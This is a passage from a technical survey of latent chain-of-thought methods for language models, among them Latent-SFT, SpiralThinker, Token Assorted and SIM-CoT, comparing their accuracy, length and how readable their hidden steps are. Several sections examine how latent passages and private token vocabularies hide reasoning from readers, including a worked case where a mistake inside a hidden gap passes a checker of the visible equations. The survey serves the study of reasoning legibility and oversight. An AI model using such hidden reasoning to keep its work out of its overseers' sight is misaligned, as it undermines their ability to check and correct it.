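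The plots don't give distances, but they can't exaggerate the separation, because projecting points onto fewer dimensions never moves them further apart. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also found that disturbing the latent vectors rarely changed the answer, and they conclude that the vectors are placeholders with little interpretable content. The plots alone can't support that conclusion. A vector far from the embeddings is an unfamiliar input, but it may still be readable, because the logit lens works as long as the vector gives the right token a high score. Carmen's 30, 40 and 70 also came from the hidden states of a Coconut model.

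Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, found the same separation in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and in a 7-billion-parameter model, along with large differences in mean and variance. The small Llama model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and predict output tokens, so sharing the matrix doesn't remove the mismatch. They suggest the damage starts in the earliest layers, whose normalisation settings were trained only on token embeddings during pretraining. They also found that token embeddings vary mostly along a small share of the available directions, so an unconstrained vector can easily leave the region they occupy.

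### Ways to add the constraint

One correction needs no training. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats the hidden state as a weighted sum of the rows of W and converts it into roughly the same sum of token embeddings. *SkillMem* (2026) gives the map as

latent input = h · Wₐ, with Wₐ ≈ W⁺ · E

where E is the embedding table and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. Some mismatch remains afterwards, which *SkillMem* allows for with an error term. In a model that uses the same matrix for E and W, the product W⁺ · E works out to the identity, so the map by itself changes nothing. It can't help the small Llama model in Deng's plots.

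The other methods need training, and they apply the constraint in different places:

- The method builds the latent vector partly or wholly out of the model's next-token prediction, as a soft token does.
- A distance loss pulls the latent vector toward a target vector. The loss is often 1 − cos(target, latent vector), which is zero when the two point in the same direction.
- The training objective rewards the model for predicting, at each latent position, the tokens of the written step that the position replaces.

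A distance loss helps a reader interpret latent vectors only if its targets come from the embedding table. *Monet* (2025), a method for reasoning about images, uses the cosine loss above at every layer, but its targets are latent vectors that encode pictures, so the loss doesn't bring the vectors closer to words. Hidden states from a written chain of thought are also risky targets. *SHIFT* (2026) examines a document-retrieval model trained to match such states and finds that the teacher's hidden states at different reasoning steps were already very similar. The student copied this redundancy, and its latent vectors became nearly interchangeable. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), a component called HybridLink replaces the output matrix and the embedding table during latent passages, and a reader can translate each latent step into its nearest token embedding.

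### Latent Thoughts Tuning: a partial constraint

Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, mix the hidden state with a soft token:

latent input = α · h + (1 − α) · soft token

The soft token covers the top 80% or 90% of the probability, and α, the weight on the latent vector h, is 0.6 for every model size. Liu and colleagues prove that mixing in the soft token moves h closer to the vocabulary. They use the region containing every possible average of token embeddings as a stand-in for the token manifold. The soft token is always inside this region, so if h lies a distance D outside it, the mixture lies at most α · D outside.

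In the toy vocabulary, the hidden state (5, 5) has a soft token of almost exactly (3, 2). The mixture is 0.6 · (5, 5) + 0.4 · (3, 2) = (4.2, 3.8). It is 2.2 units from e(6), compared with 3.6 for the hidden state, but still further from e(6) than e(5) is.

They also derive the best value of α by treating h and the soft token as two noisy measurements of an ideal latent vector:

α = (σₑ² − ρ) / (σₕ² + σₑ² − 2ρ + λ · D²)

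Here σₕ² and σₑ² are the average squared errors of h and the soft token, ρ measures how strongly those errors vary together, and λ is the penalty for moving away from the vocabulary. The larger D is, the smaller α should be. Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output embedding matrices, which should put its hidden states further from the vocabulary than those of the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, which use one matrix for both. By this formula the 8B model should need a smaller α, but the experiments used 0.6 for all three models, so they don't test this.

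Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to write out solutions to GSM8K problems.
2. Liu and colleagues run the model over those solutions and find the tokens to which it gives a probability below 0.7 (0.6 for the largest model). They insert a few latent positions at each of these places, and the model trains on the result with raw hidden states as the latent inputs.
3. The mixture replaces the raw hidden state, and training continues.

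The finished model determines when to take a latent step, and it takes more of them on harder questions. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Soft Thinking | Latent Thoughts Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.9% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.5% | 50.3% | 44.5% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 41.5% | 66.0% | 68.8% |

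Adding a small network between the two spaces raised the largest model to 70.3%. Coconut did worse on the 8-billion-parameter model than on the 3-billion one, which fits the mismatch argument. Soft Thinking, which uses no hidden state in its inputs, came within three points of the mixture on the largest model, so the vocabulary component alone could account for most of the improvement over Coconut there.

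On the largest model, the method produced 24.1% fewer text tokens than the written baseline (167.5 against 220.7). This count excludes the latent steps, each of which requires a forward pass, so the reduction in computation is smaller. The example solutions are still written out in full, with latent steps scattered through them.

### Latent-SFT: building every vector from the vocabulary

Deng and colleagues go further and remove the raw hidden state from the input altogether. Their method, Latent-SFT, feeds back

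z = Σᵥ αᵥ · e(v), with α = softmax(W h / τ)

This is a soft token over the whole vocabulary, with temperature τ. The formal definition only requires z to be a linear combination of token embeddings, which almost any vector satisfies because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the embeddings have dimensions. The real constraint comes from the softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1.

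Soft Thinking uses the same formula without training. Latent-SFT teaches the model which mixtures to produce, and it first has to create them:

1. Deng and colleagues cut each written solution into short segments, of two or four tokens in the school-mathematics experiments, and put a placeholder after each segment. A copy of the model, the encoder, reads the solution up to the placeholder, and the formula turns its hidden state there into a mixture.
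2. The main model must write the rest of the solution from the question and the mixtures so far, while a mask hides the segments they cover. A mixture that leaves out something the later text needs therefore raises the loss. The encoder trains first, then the main model, then both together.
3. The mixtures become targets, and the main model learns to produce them without seeing the written solution.

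The objective in the last stage is

loss = average KL(target mixture ‖ model's prediction) + average of −log p(correct token)

The first term applies at latent positions and the second to ordinary text. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match. Fresh Gumbel noise changes the targets at every training step so that the model doesn't memorise the encoder's quirks. The whole procedure took 89 hours on eight GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model.

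| Model and test | Written reasoning | Latent-SFT | Latent-SFT with raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, four school-mathematics sets | 53.8%, 56.5 tokens | 55.8%, 10.3 steps | 47.7%, 10.1 steps |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 73.8%, 2,766 tokens | 79.8%, 759 steps | 67.8%, 698 steps |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 17.7%, 4,016 tokens | 19.2%, 1,484 steps | 7.8%, 1,509 steps |

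Latent-SFT's chains are 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter than the written ones, but the larger figure is largely due to a wordy baseline. On the main school-mathematics set, Latent-SFT took 12.8 steps with two tokens per segment and 6.8 steps with four, which implies that the written solutions it was trained to compress had 26 or 27 tokens. That is close to the 25 tokens of CODI's written counterpart, whereas the baseline here used 70. Compared with its training solutions, Latent-SFT's chains are about two or four times shorter, in line with the segment length. On AIME 2024, all models had a limit of about 4,000 reasoning tokens. The written baseline averaged 4,016, so the limit probably cut off many of its solutions.

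Deng and colleagues also claim that their latent steps follow several solutions at once. They had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem and measured how much probability the latent steps gave to the tokens of each one. They turned these scores into shares P that sum to 1, and computed an effective number of solutions:

N = exp(−Σ P log P)

N averaged between three and four, and they count anything above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning.

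This measure is seriously flawed because the shares always sum to 1. If the latent steps gave four solutions equally tiny probabilities, each would still have a share of one quarter, and N would be 4. The alternative solutions also share most of their numbers and symbols and reach the same answer, so a model that follows one of them will give the others some probability too. Latent-SFT also starts from pretrained models, whereas Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch.

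### A\*-Thought-V2: a constraint on the prediction only

In *A\*-Thought-V2*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep part of each solution as text and turn the rest into latent steps. To choose the latent steps, they compute hidden states for the question, each reasoning step and the final solution, and project them into three dimensions with PCA. They then measure the angle between each step's movement and the straight line from question to solution. Steps with an angle above 90° become latent (they also tried a 60° threshold). Words typical of these steps include "wait", "wrong", "maybe" and "reconsider", so the method mostly hides the model's checks and second thoughts.

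A compressed step becomes one latent position. If the step has l tokens, training uses

latent input = (1 / l) · Σⱼ e(tokenⱼ)

target for token v = (number of times v occurs in the step) / l

The loss at that position is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's predicted distribution, with a weight of 0.1 to 0.3 relative to the loss on ordinary text. Training has only one stage, apart from 17 minutes of data preparation.

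If John's step 1200/20=60 is five tokens long, the target gives each token a probability of 0.2. The false step 20/1200=60 has the same target, because averaging discards the order. Even if a model matched its target perfectly, a reader would see the step's tokens without their order. In a long step, the most frequent tokens, such as commas and "the", would have the highest probabilities.

When it answers questions, the model feeds back its raw last-layer hidden state, as Coconut does, instead of these averaged embeddings. Training therefore constrains the model's prediction at a latent position but leaves the vector that enters the next position as unconstrained as before.

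Xu and colleagues trained two models on written mathematics solutions and tested them on four mathematics and two science benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy and response length with the 90° threshold.

| Model | Original model | Fine-tuned on the full written solutions | A\*-Thought-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.1%, 28,358 tokens | 89.0%, 16,158 tokens | 91.5%, 13,462 tokens |
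| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.1%, 23,390 tokens | 92.9%, 14,024 tokens | 93.9%, 11,785 tokens |

Xu and colleagues report that A\*-Thought-V2 nearly halves response length on the larger model compared with the original model, though ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions produces about four fifths of that saving. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, A\*-Thought-V2 shortens responses by about 16% and gains 1.0 to 2.5 points.

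The settings also allow only four latent passages of up to 32 steps each per response, or 128 steps in total. Even at that limit, about 99% of an average-length response from the larger model is text.

The soft targets still matter a great deal. The 27-billion-parameter model averaged 94.5% on three years of AIME problems. Removing the soft targets lowered that average to 72.5%, while removing only the averaged embeddings lowered it by less than two points.

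### What the constraint improves

The clearest gain is stability. Liu and colleagues plotted the 8-billion-parameter model's latent vectors for twenty problems. Under Coconut, the vectors for different problems converged to nearly the same point within two steps, but with the mixture they stayed apart through all six. Stability also matters for reading the vectors as text, because no method can recover problem-specific text from vectors that are the same for every problem.

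Unstable latent steps can be worse than filler tokens that carry no information. Without the mixture, the same model scored 45.3%, compared with 61.6% when filler tokens replaced the latent steps.

Pulling latent vectors back toward the vocabulary improved accuracy in both direct comparisons with raw hidden states. Reverting to raw hidden states lowered Latent-SFT's accuracy by 8 to 12 points in the tests above. It lowered Latent Thoughts Tuning's accuracy by 8.0 points on the 3-billion-parameter model and 23.5 points on the largest.

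It is unclear whether closeness to the token embeddings makes reasoning succeed. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) compares each latent input with the embedding of the matching token in a written solution. The distance was similar for correct and wrong answers, but correct answers were associated with latent hidden states that matched later points in the written solution.

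In *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, successful reasoning tended to stay connected to the region of the base model's ordinary hidden states, while failed reasoning was more often detached from it. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns distance from embeddings rather than from hidden states. A latent vector may need to lead to familiar hidden states without itself being close to a word's embedding.

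Legibility has improved the least. The first of these two studies also listed the ten token embeddings nearest to each latent input and found little overlap with the written solution. Latent Thoughts Tuning does not test whether its latent vectors can be read as text. On its largest model, the soft token comes from the same last-layer hidden state that goes into the mixture, so logging the soft token would only repeat what the logit lens already shows.

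Latent-SFT should be the easiest to read, since every input is a weighted list of tokens. In the one example Deng and colleagues print, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 3 and 4 of them, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The written solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. Joined together, the top tokens of the latent steps contain 47, 000, 9218 and 18, with some stray brackets and an equals sign. Someone who knows the solution can find 9, 2 and 18 there, but 16 does not appear. Deng and colleagues describe the tokens as unintelligible to humans.

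A complete log of the weights would be a sufficient readout in the strict sense, but a person couldn't follow it. Each mixture has to stand for two or more written tokens, and the top token can show only one of them. Training also rewards mixtures that help the model finish the solution, whether or not their top tokens make sense together.

### Latent positions as a separate cluster

Xu and colleagues plotted the hidden states of the 9-billion-parameter A\*-Thought-V2 model on one AIME problem. The latent positions form a compact cluster, apart from the text positions. This looks like the gap in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, but that study compared latent vectors with token embeddings. The plot compares hidden states only with each other, so it can't show how far the latent vectors lie from the vocabulary.

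Training should produce some separation between text and latent hidden states. Text positions learn to predict one token, while latent positions learn to spread probability over a whole step. Since both use the same W, their hidden states have to differ. In the toy vocabulary, (5, 5) predicts 6 and (−5, −5) predicts 4, while (0, 0), halfway between them, gives all three numerals the same probability. Xu and colleagues describe the latent cluster as lying in an intermediate region in three dimensions, which is consistent with this example. They also found higher entropy at latent positions, which they attribute mainly to the broader targets.

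So the latent steps can still be readable despite the cluster, because the logit lens applies W to a hidden state wherever it lies, and the training objective here directly pushes the lens output toward the tokens of the compressed step. But the cluster isn't evidence that they are readable. The model learned to predict its targets from averaged embeddings, and its predictions could drift once it receives raw hidden states instead. A tight cluster could also mean that the latent steps differ little from one another, and a plot of a single problem can't show whether they differ between problems.

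In one printed AIME solution, the model derives 132, writes that this should be the answer, and takes two latent steps. The text then resumes mid-sentence with "as we did", and the output shows only numbered placeholders for the missing part. Xu and colleagues don't report what the logit lens finds there, although this would be easy to test. They could list the top tokens at each latent position while the model answers new questions, then count how many appear in a written check of the same answer and how many in a check from an unrelated problem.

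## Mixing latent passages with written text

A\*-Thought-V2 keeps most of a solution in words and makes only some of its steps latent. Several other designs also mix written and latent steps, and some hide a much larger share of the reasoning. Writing a number as a token fixes its exact value for every later step, while a few latent steps can replace a lot of prose. The reader gets a solution with gaps, and what is missing depends on which steps the designer hides, how long the latent passages are, and what makes the model switch between latent and written steps.

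### Where the gaps go

The simplest rules choose which steps to hide by their position. *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) hides the opening of a solution, and *SpiralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2025) hides every other step. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts latent exploration before written verification.

Other rules use content to decide which steps become latent. *HybridCoT* keeps mathematical operations as text and makes the reasoning around them latent. *Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning* presents HyRea, which hides the steps with the lowest entropy, where the model assigns high probability to what comes next. Latent Thoughts Tuning does almost the reverse, inserting latent steps where the model's confidence is low. Both rules make sense for accuracy, but HyRea's suits a reader better, because it leaves the least predictable steps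 in words.

The designer also has to set the length of each passage. SpiralThinker gives every hidden step the same number of latent positions, five or six, and Token Assorted uses one position for every 16 tokens of text. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces each run of dropped tokens with one latent step, however long the run.

A model can learn from its training examples to switch between latent passages and written text in a fixed pattern, such as alternation. The switching can also result from a training schedule. Su and colleagues randomly vary the length of the latent opening across training examples, and the trained model ends the opening by writing a marker.

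In other designs, the model decides at every position whether to switch. Zhou and colleagues add a small network to make this decision, HyRea uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to switch, and the agent in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* also learns when to enter and leave latent mode. *SwiReasoning* needs no further training. According to Zhou and colleagues, it uses the model's confidence to alternate between soft tokens and written ones. Its premise is that purely latent reasoning spreads probability over several paths and so has trouble settling on one solution. That fits poorly with the evidence that pretrained models given soft tokens mostly follow the top token.

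A fixed pattern of switching between text and latent passages lets a reader know in advance which steps will be missing. If the model instead learns when to switch, the training objective determines which steps are hidden, and rewarding short answers encourages the model to hide more.

### Token Assorted: codes for the opening of a solution

Su and colleagues compress text into codes, which are extra entries in the model's vocabulary. The model chooses a code and feeds it back like any other token, so a code isn't strictly a latent step, but a person can't read it.

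The codes come from a vector-quantised autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that squeezes its input through a small set of reusable vectors and then tries to rebuild it:

1. An encoder turns each chunk of 16 tokens into a vector x.
2. The nearest vector e in a codebook of 1,024 vectors replaces x. The position of e in the codebook is the code.
3. A decoder receives the codebook vectors, together with an embedding of the question, and tries to reproduce the text.

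The training objective is

loss = reconstruction error + ‖x̄ − e‖² + β · ‖x − ē‖²

A bar marks a vector that the training step treats as fixed. The reconstruction error favours codes that preserve the text, and the other two terms pull the codebook vector and the encoder's output toward each other.

Each code stands for 16 tokens of text, but a choice among 1,024 codes carries at most 10 bits, less than one ordinary token can. The decoder must therefore fill in most of the wording from the question and from what such solutions usually contain. Su and colleagues argue that the decoder eases safety concerns because it can turn codes back into readable text, but they report no test of how accurate that text is. Their example responses show the codes only as numbers, without the decoded text. When asked for the number of ways to choose 2 items from 15, the model emits five codes and then text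 that starts in the middle of a formula, with an equals sign.

To train the reasoning model, Su and colleagues replace the first m tokens of each written solution with codes and leave the rest as text. For each example, they choose m at random, from zero up to a limit that varies between 0 and 256. If each limit is equally likely, m averages about 73 tokens, which are replaced by four to five codes. This mixture lets the model learn the new codes in one stage, alongside ordinary text.

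They compared this rule with three others. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Training solutions | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 4.6% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| All text | 14.1% | 25.2% | 33.4% |
| Codes for the opening (Token Assorted) | 17.8% | 28.1% | 37.9% |
| Codes for a random half of the chunks | 15.1% | 20.5% | 36.3% |
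| Codes for everything, introduced in stages | 7.8% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| Codes for everything from the start | 5.6% | 11.8% | 15.0% |

Models that reasoned entirely in codes did only one to six points better than models that didn't reason at all. Su and colleagues suggest that keeping some written text helps because it links the unfamiliar codes to language the model already knows.

The case for starting from the left is weaker. On the 8-billion-parameter model, random replacement scores 1.6 points lower on average across seven test sets, but it is slightly ahead on average when one set is left out. That set has 30 questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, of which the left-to-right rule solved about nine and random replacement about five. Random replacement also hides half of every solution, which is usually more than the 73 tokens that the left-to-right rule hides on average.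 The comparison therefore can't show whether the position or the amount of hidden text affects the scores.

Responses shrank modestly, from 655 to 518 tokens on the smallest model, from 643 to 514 on the middle one, and from 579 to 514 on the largest. The training examples replace at most 256 tokens with 16 codes, so a model that follows them can shorten a response by at most about 240 tokens, however long its solution is.

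On short problems, the same limit allows the codes to replace nearly all the written reasoning. Token Assorted's responses averaged 10.9 tokens on ProsQA's logic puzzles, compared with 49.4 for written reasoning and 8.2 for a model that writes only the answer. Accuracy rose from 77.5% with written reasoning to 96.2%, but the reader sees almost no reasoning.

### SpiralThinker: alternate steps, refined in place

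Piao and Park put each training solution into two versions, one with the odd steps hidden and one with the even steps hidden. When the model answers a question it begins with a latent passage, so it always hides the first step. Each hidden step works like this:

1. Placeholders enter the model after the text so far, and the model makes a pass over them. There are five of these, or six for StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions.
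2. A small adapter network takes the hidden states at those positions and rescales them to the typical size of a token embedding.
3. The rescaled vectors replace the placeholders as inputs, and the model runs again. This repeats three to five times, depending on the dataset.
4. The model then writes the next step in words.

Coconut's latent steps follow one another, each at a new position. SpiralThinker instead revises the same few vectors several times.

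A matching loss keeps the revisions on course. It resembles CODI's, but applies at the end of every hidden step instead of only before the answer:

matching loss = (1/L) Σₗ |hₗ(end of latent passage) − hₗ(end of written step)| / σₗ

The second vector comes from a frozen copy of the model that learned to write out every step. L is the number of layers, and σₗ adjusts for the spread of values at each layer. Later rounds of revision get more weight than earlier ones.

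The revisions help little without the matching loss. On GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.5% with neither the revisions nor the matching loss. The revisions alone gave 45.7%, the matching loss alone 48.7%, and the two together 56.6%. On the same test, CODI scored 51.0% and Coconut 49.9%, while a model that wrote out all its reasoning scored 62.0%.

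Piao and Park say they didn't design SpiralThinker to speed up reasoning. Their figures for computation depend on the unit they use. They count one revision of a latent passage as one forward pass, though it covers five or six positions. The last column of the table counts each position separately, using their averages for passages and revisions.

| Test | Written reasoning: accuracy, passes | SpiralThinker: accuracy, text tokens | Passes, by passage | Passes, by position |
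|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Aug | 62.0%, 30.6 | 56.6%, 14.0 | 22.5 | 57 |
| ProsQA | 97.6%, 44.7 | 99.4%, 33.6 | 44.9 | 90 |
| StrategyQA | 64.2%, 77.1 | 63.3%, 39.8 | 46.2 | 78 |

The model can process the positions of one passage in parallel, so counting by passage better reflects waiting time. Counting by position is closer to the total computation, and by that measure SpiralThinker saves none on any of the three tests, though it shortens the visible text by a quarter to a half.

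### Keeping the numbers in text

Hiding steps by position can remove a crucial calculation as easily as a filler phrase. To avoid this, *HybridCoT* chooses which steps to hide based on their content. On hard mathematics tests, including AIME, it reaches 94% of the performance of a fine-tuned model that reasons only in text, while using 1.97 times less computation.

According to Zhou and colleagues, HybridCoT writes each block of text in full, compresses it into latent tokens, and then keeps only the mathematical spans of that text in context. The saving comes from a shorter context in later passes, not from writing fewer tokens. If so, a log could preserve the full text, because every word appears before the model discards it. The log still wouldn't show what the model retained, because later steps depend on the compressed version.

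Zhou and colleagues' own method, VITAL, never writes the hidden text. At each position a small two-layer network computes a probability from the hidden state:

p(write) = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · hₜ))

If the result is at least 0.5, the model writes a token and feeds back that token's embedding. Otherwise it feeds back hₜ unchanged, as Coconut does.

The training examples come from written solutions. A separate model, LLMLingua-2, scores the importance of every token, and Zhou and colleagues keep the top 20% within each reasoning step so that the kept tokens don't all come from one or two steps. As in Coconut, each training stage converts one more reasoning step to the mixed format. The model is then trained with reinforcement learning.

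The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on three mathematics sets (GSM8K with natural-language solutions, MATH and MATH500) and on ARC-C, a set of school science questions. HRPO, from Yue and colleagues, writes a token at every step, so by design it does not shorten the reasoning.

| Method | Mathematics, average of three sets | ARC-C | Tokens and latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 46.7% | 57.6% | 312 |
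| HRPO | 39.4% | 53.7% | 526 |
| Token Assorted | 38.2% | 66.0% | 150 |
| VITAL | 34.4% | 63.2% | 89 |
| VITAL with reinforcement learning | 43.9% | 71.6% | 96 |

VITAL's chains are the shortest, but its accuracy depends on reinforcement learning, which the written baseline and Token Assorted didn't receive. Before that stage, VITAL scored below Token Assorted on all four sets. Afterward, it averaged higher than written reasoning across the four sets (50.8% against 49.4%), but only because of ARC-C, and it still scored lower on mathematics.

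Accuracy also depends modestly on which tokens are kept. On four sets of school mathematics problems, the same model averaged 65.4% when it kept the most important tokens, 64.1% with random ones and 62.1% with the least important. Coconut, which keeps none, averaged 62.0%, and written reasoning averaged 71.3%. Zhou and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter model during reasoning, and its accuracy fell less than Coconut's. They attribute this to the written tokens, which turn a drifting vector back into a definite value.

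The text VITAL writes contains proportionally more numbers and fewer function words than an ordinary solution. Readers therefore see scattered figures, often without the words that explain what they refer to. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that this may make the model's behaviour less transparent than full written reasoning would.

### Abstract Chain-of-Thought: a private vocabulary

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, also aim to shorten the model's reasoning, but without continuous vectors. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, gives the model a reserved set of new tokens with no assigned meaning. The model writes a short sequence of these and then answers in ordinary language. In one illustration, thirteen tokens with names such as C, AE and F replace an eight-step solution to a problem about a car journey.

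The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model first has to learn to use them. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The model receives the question, a written solution, a row of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract positions can draw on the written solution, but a mask prevents the answer from doing so. Anything the answer takes from the solution has to pass through the abstract positions.
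2. The written solution disappears. The model generates its own abstract tokens from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning then favours sequences of tokens that lead to good responses, as judged by another language model. Ramji and colleagues report up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, with performance comparable to written reasoning on mathematics, instruction-following and questions that require several facts.

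With discrete tokens, the model can sample different rows for the same question, so majority voting and ordinary reinforcement learning work without added noise. A log of the tokens also records every input exactly and takes far less space than a log of the vectors.

But the log is no easier to read than a row of vectors, and there is no decoder to turn the abstract tokens into text. Unlike Token Assorted's codes, these tokens never had to correspond to a particular passage. Ramji and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, since the model can reason differently from the written solution.

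They found that a few abstract tokens occur very often and most occur rarely, as words do, and take this as a sign that the tokens represent meaningful concepts. This is weak evidence, because training could have led the model to reuse a few tokens regardless of meaning. In the first round of training, the tokens are chosen at random, so their identities can't contain anything about the solution, and any information the answer gets from them must come through the hidden states at their positions. The finished model may likewise use the tokens partly as places to compute, in which case a dictionary of their meanings would miss some of the reasoning.

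### An error inside a gap

In one of Piao and Park's test problems, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. SpiralThinker wrote only one step, 2\*80=160, between two latent passages, and gave the correct total of 260. The table assumes the latent passages did the reference solution's missing steps, and adds two invented mistakes.

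| Step | Correct | Mistake in the opening passage | Mistake in the closing passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 4 × 20 = 80 | 3 × 20 = 60 | 4 × 20 = 80 |
| Written | 2\*80=160 | 2\*60=120 | 2\*80=160 |
| Hidden | 20 + 160 + 80 = 260 | 20 + 120 + 60 = 200 | 160 + 80 = 240 |
| Answer | 260 | 200 | 240 |

A reader sees only the written step and the answer. A program that checks each visible equation would accept all three versions, because 2 × 60 is 120.

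A careful reader can still catch the mistake in the opening passage. Charleston should have 80 sheep, but the written step uses 60, so the error happened earlier. The text doesn't show whether the model misread "4 times", multiplied wrongly or took the 60 from somewhere else.

When the mistake is in the final latent passage, the visible reasoning is correct and only the answer is wrong. The total is 20 short, which suggests that the model left out Seattle, but an addition error could produce the same total. A reader who doesn't already know the answer has to redo the sum to notice the mistake.

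Readers can see the result of a latent passage only if a later written step uses it. In arithmetic this is easier because each equation repeats its inputs, but reasoning in words often doesn't repeat them. When asked whether amoebas can get cancer, SpiralThinker wrote that cancer arises from abnormal cell growth and division, went through a latent passage, and concluded that amoebas cannot get it. The reference solution relies on the fact that amoebas have only one cell. SpiralThinker's text never mentions this, so a reader can't tell whether the model used the fact or guessed.

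A reader needs a second mechanism to learn what happened in the latent passages. Piao and Park tried a simple one on a single mathematics problem, listing the token embeddings nearest to each latent vector as the model revised it. The first position was close to a multiplication sign, the third moved toward the correct intermediate result, and the last two were often close to the marker that ends the passage. For the closing passage of the sheep problem, such a list might include 160 and 80 but not 20. A decoder trained for the purpose could in principle write out the whole missing step.

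## Training a decoder that turns latent steps into text

A decoder for latent steps is a language model that takes a latent vector and writes out the reasoning step it represents. Researchers can train one on a finished reasoning model, but the designs in this section train the two together, and most also adjust the latent steps to reduce the decoder's errors. If the vector for John's first step doesn't hold enough information to rebuild 3\*400=1200, the loss rises and training changes the vector. This training has improved accuracy in most tests so far, and the decoder gives readers whole equations or sentences instead of lists of tokens. It is much less certain that the text describes the model's own calculation, because a decoder can write a plausible step using little information from the vector.

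### SIM-CoT: a loss for every step

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a failure of Coconut. Accuracy generally improved as latent steps were added, up to four. With five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell to 12.5%, below the 19.1% that GPT-2 gets with no reasoning. In the collapsed model the latent vectors were nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a successful run of the same length. The logit lens showed mostly numbers, and operators such as + and − had almost disappeared.

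They blame the training signal, because neither Coconut nor CODI specifies which latent step should hold which written step. SIM-CoT (supervised implicit chain of thought) adds this information:

1. The model reads the question and takes K latent steps.
2. For each latent step, a decoder with the same architecture as the model receives the vector zₖ and must write the k-th step of the written solution. It receives neither the question nor the other latent steps.
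3. The model writes the answer as usual.

The training objective is

loss = λ₁ · Σₖ −log p(written stepₖ | zₖ) + λ₂ · (−log p(answer | question, z₁ … z_K))

The error in the first term passes back through the decoder into zₖ, then into the model that computed zₖ. For John's problem, the decoder has to write 3\*400=1200 from z₁ and 1200/20=60 from z₂. When Wei and colleagues build on Coconut, they use two vectors for each written step.

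During training, the decoder receives the latent vector and the correct earlier tokens of the step it is writing. Once it has 3\*400=, it can compute 1200 itself. The vector therefore needs to encode the two numbers and the multiplication, but the loss does little to make it encode the product. When the decoded text includes a product, the decoder may have computed it rather than read it from the vector.

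After training, the model no longer needs the decoder, so running it takes no more compute than running Coconut or CODI. Anyone who wants the text can run the decoder on the stored vectors. In one example about a harvest of 120 watermelons, the decoder outputs 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21. The model keeps taking latent steps after it has reached the answer, and these decode to the answer again, so Wei and colleagues leave them out of the examples. Every example they print ends in the correct answer.

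### Accuracy and length

The models were trained on GSM8K-Aug, whose solutions are written only as equations. The table gives accuracy on its test set, with and without SIM-CoT's decoder loss, and average response length, counting latent steps.

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut: without, with | CODI: without, with | Length: written, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 36.6%, 44.8% | 42.0%, 42.6% | 27.6, 12.2 |
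| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.4% | 33.2%, 42.2% | 52.7%, 56.1% | 25.3, 13.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.5% | not tested | 60.8%, 62.3% | 27.7, 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7% | not tested | 61.1%, 64.1% | 27.4, 7.2 |

The decoder loss raises Coconut's accuracy by eight or nine points and CODI's by 0.6 to 3.4. On GPT-2, Coconut with the decoder loss beats written reasoning. Wei and colleagues say that SIM-CoT also closes the gap to written reasoning on larger models, but it still trails by 2.3 points on the 1-billion-parameter model, 9.2 on the 3-billion one and 7.6 on the 8-billion one. The larger models do better on three other sets of arithmetic problems, where SIM-CoT on top of CODI averages 65.2% with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 62.6% for written reasoning. CODI alone already reaches 64.4% there.

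The paper's introduction also gives a gain of 4.3 points over CODI on GPT-2, but the results show a gain of 0.6 points on GSM8K-Aug and 0.3 on the other sets. The 4.3 figure matches the gain over Coconut on those other sets.

Gains over Coconut depend heavily on how well the researchers trained Coconut, so a method that beats it by nine points in one paper might be no better than the Coconut in another. Coconut's accuracy on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model is 33.2% here, but Piao and Park got 49.9% with a model of the same size. That is higher than the accuracy of Coconut with the decoder loss in this table.

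Wei and colleagues report speedups of 2.3 times for GPT-2 and 1.9 times for the 1-billion-parameter model. These are ratios of the token counts in the table (27.6 to 12.2, and 25.3 to 13.2), and the paper gives no running times.

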